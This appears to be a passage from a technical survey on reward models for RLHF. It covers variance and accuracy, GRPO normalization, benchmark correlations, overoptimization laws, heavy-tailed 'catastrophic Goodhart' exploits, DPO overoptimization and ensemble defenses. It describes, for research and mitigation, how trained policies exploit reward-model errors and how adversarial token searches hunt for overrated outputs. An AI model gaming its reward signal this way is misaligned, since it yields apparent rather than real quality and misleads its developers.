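Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the gold reward. They fitted five reward models to preference data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy instead of the dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which didn't change how it ranked the responses to any prompt.

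| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Shrunken gold reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
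| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The shrunken gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The advantage didn't last, because with enough training on a proxy, the gold reward levels off sooner and can fall, as the next section explains. Policies trained on accurate reward models, however, reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

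After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But these correlations cover only six reward models, and accuracy looks especially bad because Razin and colleagues designed the most accurate one to train the policy slowly. In three similar experiments with a 1B policy, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 for variance and from 0.29 to 0.89 for the combined measure. Variance predicted the rise in proxy reward much better than the rise in gold reward.

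They then trained six starting policies on four public reward models for two epochs. The table gives the increase in gold reward, averaged over three runs. The number beside each reward model is its accuracy on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models.

| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
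| Pythia-1B, SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

The best reward model changed with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B worked best for the fine-tuned 1B Llama, though it scored 16 points below the leader on RewardBench. The benchmark leader still came first for four of the six policies, but its lead on one of them is within the noise. RM-Gemma-2B shows the danger of high reward variance without accuracy. It had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it always produced the largest rise in the reward model's own score. On the fine-tuned 3B Llama, that score rose by 0.87 while the gold reward rose by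 0.24, the smallest gold reward increase among the four reward models.

### What reward normalization fixes

Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 60 would give it the same gap as the wide model, so some of the effect is only a matter of scale. Razin and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling each reward model so that its scores for 5,000 sampled responses, ten for each of 500 prompts, had a total variance of 1. But that total includes differences between prompts, which don't affect training. The gold reward's variance within prompts was 0.256, so about three-quarters of its total variance came from differences between prompts. Part of the proxies' early lead over the gold reward could therefore come from the choice of scale.

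A second scheme divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. This gives every reward model the same average variance, but the variance can still differ from prompt to prompt. The shrunken gold reward would still give nearly equal scores to all responses on half of the prompts. With a 1B Pythia policy, the correlation between the original variance and the rise in the proxy reward stayed at 0.94. The correlation with the rise in gold reward was 0.28, down from 0.41 under the usual scheme, so the evidence that variance matters for true quality is weaker here.

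GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group. If a group contains one good and one bad response from the opening example, their advantages are +1 and −1 under both the narrow and the wide model. In principle, this also removes the effect of shrinking the gold reward, since multiplying all the scores for a prompt by the same factor no longer changes the update.

But dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies noise as well as small meaningful gaps. If a group contains eight equally good answers whose scores differ by random errors of about 0.01, GRPO scales these errors up until they influence the update as much as the scores in a group with one clearly better answer. Without the division, low variance would have kept the update small where the reward model has no reliable preference.

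The division also leaves the relative spacing of the scores unchanged. For example, two reward models might both correctly rank an excellent, a decent and a worthless answer, but one scores them 1, 0.99 and 0 and the other 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Scores for the three answers | GRPO advantage, excellent | Decent | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.99, 0 | 0.72 | 0.70 | −1.41 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

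With the first set of scores, training reinforces the decent answer almost as strongly as the excellent one. If the decent answer is much more common, it can displace the excellent one, as in the earlier example of collapsing coverage.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints each, such as starting the response with a verb. A partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only for meeting both. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the partial reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. But the policy sometimes learned a rarely met constraint quickly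 under the partial reward, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Razin and colleagues also repeated part of their comparison of public reward models with GRPO. For the 1B Pythia policy, the rise in gold reward still ranged from 0.067 to 0.131 depending on the reward model. For the fine-tuned 1B Llama, the four results lay between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to rank. The reward models that produced the smallest and largest rises for Pythia had the same accuracy on the policy's responses, and the one with the higher variance did worse, so accuracy and variance can't fully explain the results. The paper doesn't compare GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the variance effect this division removes in practice.

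### Three studies from 2024

Before the theory appeared, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies on all three tasks they tested. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Training each reward model for different lengths of time gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

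The study attributes the result to overfitting by the most accurate reward models. Its reward records partly fit the variance explanation. The reward models that trained the smallest T5 best gave more variable rewards than the most accurate models on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality. The evidence that more accurate reward models can train worse policies is also weak. The final evaluation used other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones under test. In addition, the best of many noisy runs will often come from the middle of the accuracy range simply because most of the runs are there.

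Wen and colleagues avoided the problem of a poor judge by using their ten reward models, which they had fitted to labels with different shares of errors, in every role. Each in turn served as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured the outcome as the share of the possible improvement that a proxy delivered:

$$\frac{J_g(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J_g(\pi_0)}{J_g(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J_g(\pi_0)},$$

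where $J_g$ is the mean gold reward, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ are policies trained with the same settings on the proxy and on the gold reward. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The design may even flatter accuracy, because random label errors also shrink the gaps between scores. A reward model fitted to noisier labels would then have lower accuracy and lower variance at once.

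In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied the match between the policy and the reward model by training ten of each from LLaMa2-7B on different amounts of StackExchange data and running PPO on every combination. Better policies and better reward models generally improved the result, but beyond a certain point further improvements in either brought no gain.

To find out why, the researchers took the best reward model and had two of the policies answer 1,000 prompts. Human annotators compared each pair of answers without knowing which policy wrote which answer. The reward model disagreed with the annotators on 35% of pairs according to the paper's summary, and on about 40% according to its detailed account. It had done well on the responses in the preference dataset, so its accuracy there overstated how well it could rank the policies' answers. Pairs from a single policy could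 be even harder to rank, because these pairs came from two policies of different quality.

Lu and colleagues then removed the prompts that caused disagreement, which improved the trained policy. To do this without annotators, they scored each prompt using responses that the reward model might misjudge, multiplying the size of each misjudgment by the policy's probability of writing that response. Dropping the worst 20% of prompts by this score improved the result by 4.5%, while dropping a random 20% didn't help. The score worked best when the responses used to compute it were flawed answers written by GPT-4, and worst when they were adversarial text that the reward model reliably misjudged, because the policy would almost never have written such text.

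### How well benchmarks predict training results

By late 2024, high RewardBench scores had become a poor predictor of results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores correlated with worse results.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. On most items the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They first tested 113 reward models with best-of-n, in which each reward model chose among 16 answers written by the Tulu 3 8B SFT model for tasks such as mathematics and coding. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tasks.

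Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Direct preference optimization on the same preference data had raised that to 60.3, and PPO reached about the same level with any suitable reward model whose benchmark score was between 49.8 and 68.5. Low benchmark scores did predict poor results, but among the higher-scoring reward models, the ranking did little to predict how well the policy would perform. Because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, their results don't show how quickly a policy improved or how soon it got worse again.

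Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO because they didn't match the policy. Results dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO, and dropped most when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct could fail to improve the Tulu policy even though both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model. Such reward models still did well in best-of-n, and lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using a top reward model's recipe to train one from one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

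A reward model doesn't have to come from the same model family as the policy to improve it. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models built on Gemma and Llama improved Pythia policies. Christian and colleagues' work also suggests a drawback to building both on the same base, since the reward model may share that base's biases and fail to correct them.

In 2026, Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models on four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the rise in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The gap between these correlations and the 0.87 for best-of-n fits the theory, but the tests also used different tasks, and the reward models' quality varied more in one test than in the other. Correlations tend to be higher when a test includes very bad reward models as well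 as good ones.

Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the policy will turn out because it counts every ranking error against the reward model, even though some errors can speed up learning. In the earlier example of collapsing coverage, a decent response starts out three times as common as the best one and at first crowds it out. Suppose a faulty reward model scores the decent response 0. It fails to rank 43% of the policy's pairs of unequal responses correctly, but the best response now gains probability from the start. It reaches 81% in the time it would take to fall to 17% under correct rewards. The mean gold reward dips slightly at first and then reaches 0.89, against 0.82 with correct rewards over the same time.

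Their modified accuracy measure doesn't count a ranking error when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average proxy reward, since training won't make such responses more common. In the example, the faulty reward model would get a perfect score. This measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but its correlations with the rise in gold reward were also below 0.4. Weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to generate the responses didn't consistently help.

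*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. This may be partly because its comparisons and its final evaluation concern the same kind of preference. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied AI judges used as scorers and found that the most accurate judge need not train the best policy. In one comparison, which judge looked better depended on when training stopped. The policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

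### Matching a reward model to a policy

The closed form from the first section brings these results together. Write the optimal policy as $\pi_s(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}$, with $s = 1/\beta$ as the optimization pressure. Differentiating the mean gold reward with respect to $s$ gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(g,r) = \rho\,\sigma_g\,\sigma_r.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between gold and proxy reward over the policy's current responses, and $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The correlation, which accuracy roughly measures, determines whether the policy gets better or worse. The spread of the proxy reward determines how fast the policy changes. RM-Gemma-2B had plenty of spread but a weak correlation, while the shrunken gold reward had a strong correlation but little spread. The factor $\sigma_g$ depends on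 the policy's responses and not on the reward model. If all the responses are equally good, no reward model can improve the policy much. Actual policy gradient updates behave somewhat differently because they also favor responses that are already common, so the formula doesn't capture how a policy can stall on decent answers.

The main argument for testing a reward model on the policy's own responses is that all three quantities depend on those responses. The experimental support is mixed. In Razin and colleagues' four main experiments, accuracy on the policy's own responses always correlated more strongly with the rise in gold reward than accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses did, but neither correlation was strong. Wen and colleagues found that testing on the policy's own responses raised the rank correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, and lowered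 it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.

The quality of the compared responses mattered more in their tests. The most informative comparisons for PPO were between excellent and middling responses, while those for best-of-n were between middling and poor ones. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks the best responses. A sample from the starting policy may contain few such responses.

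Measuring variance requires no human labels. A team can sample ten responses to each of a few hundred training prompts, as Razin and colleagues did, and score them with each candidate reward model. Measuring accuracy on the same responses requires people or a trusted judge to compare them. Both measurements go out of date as the policy changes. In the bug-fixing example from the first section, training with $\beta = 0.25$ cuts the reward model's accuracy on pairs of unlike responses from the policy from 90% to about 3%, and makes the correlation between gold and proxy reward negative.

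## How optimization enlarges reward model errors

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selecting for high scores therefore favors overrated responses as well as good ones, and the errors grow as selection gets stronger. Whether the gold reward also keeps rising depends mostly on how the errors relate to true quality.

### Selection on noise

The mildest case is a proxy reward that equals the gold reward plus random noise. Let the gold reward $g$ and the error $e$ be independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0. Among responses with proxy reward $r$, the average gold reward is

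$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid r] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}\,r.$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and an approximate version for small errors that aren't normal. If both standard deviations are 1, half of any high score is error on average. The best of 16 draws has an average proxy reward of 2.50 and a gold reward of 1.25, compared with 1.77 under a perfect reward model. With 1,000 draws, the proxy reward is 4.58 and the gold reward is 2.29, compared with 3.24 under a perfect reward model. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards grows with more draws, but the gold reward still rises, and the error reduces the possible gain by the same 29% in both cases.

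The same is true of training with a KL penalty. The closed form multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{g/\beta}$ and $e^{e/\beta}$ separately, so a gold reward and an error that start out independent stay independent. The previous section showed that the gold reward changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)$ as optimization pressure increases. With an independent error, this is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,\,g+e) = \mathrm{Var}(g) \ge 0.$$

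Independent noise can therefore make the gains smaller but can't make the gold reward fall, as long as the closed form exists. (It doesn't exist for some extreme error distributions, covered below.)

The gold reward usually falls only if the reward model's errors are related to quality. Suppose 99% of the starting policy's responses are ordinary and the reward model scores them correctly. Their gold rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are of a kind absent from the reward model's training data. They all have a gold reward of −1, but their proxy rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

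| KL coefficient β | Share of unfamiliar responses | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 4% | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1.61 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6.82 | −0.41 |

At first, training mostly finds better ordinary responses. But a group of responses whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ gains weight in proportion to $e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so the group with the wider spread eventually dominates, however rare it was at the start. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization.

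Gao and colleagues connect both effects to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They classify selection on noise as "regressional" Goodhart and the proxy's failure on responses unlike those it learned from as "extremal" Goodhart. Because the gold reward fell in their experiments, they conclude that simple noise can't be the whole explanation.

### Laws for the rise and fall

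Gao and colleagues used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward, because tracing the gold reward's rise and fall with human ratings would have cost too much. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards.

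Two simple formulas fit the gain in gold reward. Both measure the distance from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d).$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, and $\beta$ here is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises early on, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Gao and colleagues attribute this later reduction mainly to extremal Goodhart.

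The formulas came from trying several forms, not from a theory. Still, the best-of-n formula, which was chosen using data up to 1,000 draws, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}.$$

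For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}, \qquad R^* = \beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*.$$

As an illustration, take $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.2$. The peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

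$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

so 6.25 nats corresponds to about 1,400 draws. With 60,000 draws the gain has slipped only to 1.16. Halving $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ doubles the gain at the peak to 2.5, but also moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. At 1,400 draws, the better reward model gives a gain of 1.88. A lower $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ is still worth having, but few people could afford enough draws to get the full benefit.

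In reinforcement learning, the peak depends exponentially on the ratio $\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}$. With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 0.3$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.1$, the gain peaks at 0.74, after 55 nats. Reducing $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ by a fifth moves the peak to 245 nats and raises the peak gain to 1.25. A small error in the fit can therefore lead to a large error in the predicted stopping point.

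In the experiments, $\beta$ fell roughly logarithmically as proxy size increased, for both best-of-n and PPO, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed. PPO moves much further in KL than best-of-n, so a KL distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, though PPO reached a higher peak.

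More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models need about as many comparisons as smaller ones before they do much better than chance, but they note that other results at OpenAI contradicted this, so the threshold may be specific to this setup.

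More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty only made training settle closer to the starting policy, much as early stopping would. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

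The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look different. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The draw that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", the correct answer, with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold reward of 0.55, so the gold reward model scored it above the correct answer. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, so it leaves out the larger model's own errors about what people want.

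### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the expected gain in gold reward satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, $K$ is the KL budget in nats and $M$ is the number of comparisons. In the model, all possible responses form one large pool, and $p$ is the share of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. A larger $p$ means comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for other prompts.

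The proof gives one limit for the KL budget and one for the data. It assumes that gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$, and that nobody knew the rewards when choosing the pairs to compare. The starting policy also chooses without knowing the rewards, so for any $t > 0$ its response has

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(g-\mu)}\big] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity $f$ can change when a distribution $Q$ becomes another distribution $P$:

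$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Setting $f = t(g-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Because $\sqrt{K}$ is the distance $d$, the bound also explains why the gain in Gao's experiments could grow at most in proportion to $d$ at first. As a check, $K$ is 1.84 nats for the best of 16 draws under a perfect reward model, so the bound is 1.92, slightly above the actual gain of 1.77.

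The limit from the data follows from counting the compared responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average gain of zero. The policy therefore can't do better than always picking the best of the relevant compared responses, or an average response if there are none. The expected maximum of that many normal variables, with the average response included, is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

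Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy whose gain grows at the same rate as the upper limit, up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels. A better proof could therefore lower the limit by at most a constant factor.

The table below shows the data limit for $\sigma = 1$ and a hypothetical $p$ of 0.01. The third column gives the number of best-of-n draws equivalent to the KL budget.

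| Comparisons | KL budget the data support (nats) | Equivalent draws | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 550 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 54,000 | 4.45 |

With ten times as many comparisons, the KL budget can grow by about 2.3 nats, which is equivalent to ten times as many best-of-n draws. The largest possible gain rises by only 14% to 20%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL budget grow like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In practice nobody knows $p$, so the rule is most useful for adjusting a budget that already works when the number of comparisons changes. If a team finds that 6 nats is best with 10,000 comparisons, the rule suggests about 8.3 nats with 100,000. Both budgets have to be for the same optimization method, because PPO and best-of-n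 use KL so differently.

The formula's ceiling on gold reward flattens as optimization increases, but the formula doesn't itself predict a fall. In the theory, a response's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the data, so a response that nobody has compared gets the average score. Optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models extrapolate instead, and can give high scores to bad responses that their training data doesn't cover.

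To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. For the two larger proxies, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve explained 98.9% and 97.2%. These figures fell to around 95% with noisy labels, which disagreed with the gold ranking on about a third of the pairs. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses according to the closed form instead of taking the best one.

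These fits are good, but they don't strongly favor the exact formula. A curve in $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, and some of the gain may come from this wider range. The test responses were all new to the proxies, so the model's assumptions, taken literally, would predict no gain. Its success depends on reading $p$ loosely, as a measure of how well the data generalize. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL budget at which it occurs, and no one trained a policy by reinforcement learning. They therefore support the claim that extra data bring slowly diminishing returns more firmly than they support a particular KL budget.

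### When a KL penalty fails

The limit on the gain from a given KL budget relied on extreme rewards being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what can happen otherwise. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

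If the proxy reward has such a distribution under the starting policy, then some policy has an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To build one, take the responses that score above some high threshold $t$ and raise their total probability to $1/t$. This adds about 1 or more to the mean proxy reward. The cost in KL is approximately

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{1/t}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

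The table gives the exact cost for three distributions.

| Threshold $t$ | Power law, $\Pr(X>t)=t^{-3}$ | Exponential, $\Pr(X>t)=e^{-t}$ | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 0.99 nats | 500 nats |

With the heavy-tailed power law, the required KL divergence falls toward zero as the threshold $t$ rises. At a threshold of 1,000, the new policy behaves like the starting policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces a response that the reward model greatly overrates. Its KL divergence is tiny, and its gold reward has hardly improved.
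Setting the probability of these overrated responses to a larger multiple of $1/t$ can raise the proxy reward without limit. In the closed form, the sum $Z$ is infinite, so the penalized objective has no optimal policy.

This result shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the divergence is more likely to grow along with the reward. They expect more trouble when training holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, because making rare exploits more extreme can then increase the reward more than improving ordinary responses does. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded, or if it is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare enough. An automatic test that gives 0 or 1 is bounded, so it avoids this problem, although the policy can still exploit the test's mistakes. But clipping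 a reward to bound it can remove information. For example, a floor on a stock-trading agent's reward would hide the size of very large losses, which the agent should take into account.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling, a 7B reward model, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, using a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean proxy reward by less than 0.03. Ordinary selection could raise the proxy reward far more at the same KL divergence. They could search only a small fraction of possible sequences, so a worse one may exist, but their results don't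 suggest that these reward models have heavy-tailed errors.

Light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't cause the fall in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, as in the example with unfamiliar responses above, where all the scores are normally distributed within each group but the large errors belong to bad responses. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. In either case, a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the reward model is still reliable.

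### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It starts from the closed form and solves for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

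$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right).$$

The policy thus acts as its own reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs, even without a separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

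For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak constraint, the 6.9B models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Overoptimization was worst in the 1B model. IPO was less prone to it, and the largest IPO model hardly overoptimized. This makes sense because DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap.

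Gao's reinforcement learning formula fit these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the results don't favor either formula. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the reward implied by the policy had almost no correlation with the win rate.

A three-response example from the paper shows why the loss allows this. Suppose the starting policy gives each response a probability of one third. One labeler prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with either. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, and is lowest when they are equal. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) therefore fit the data equally well, even though the second policy puts 90% of its probability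 on a response that no one has judged. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty is computed on the policy's own responses, so it would penalize this shift. The divergence from the starting policy would be 0.70 nats, and the reward model would have to score the third response highly enough to outweigh the penalty. The DPO loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't penalize the shift.

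Rafailov and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. They also added a length correction to stop DPO from favoring long summaries. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't remove overoptimization, which suggests that length was only one of several features that training exploited.

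### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

If reward models make different mistakes, disagreement between them can reveal that a high score is unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and tested two pessimistic ways to combine them. One takes the lowest of the five scores. The other subtracts a multiple of their variance from their mean:

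$$r_{\text{low}}(y) = \min_i r_i(y), \qquad r_{\text{unc}}(y) = \bar r(y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(y)-\bar r(y)\big)^2.$$

The table applies them to three invented responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
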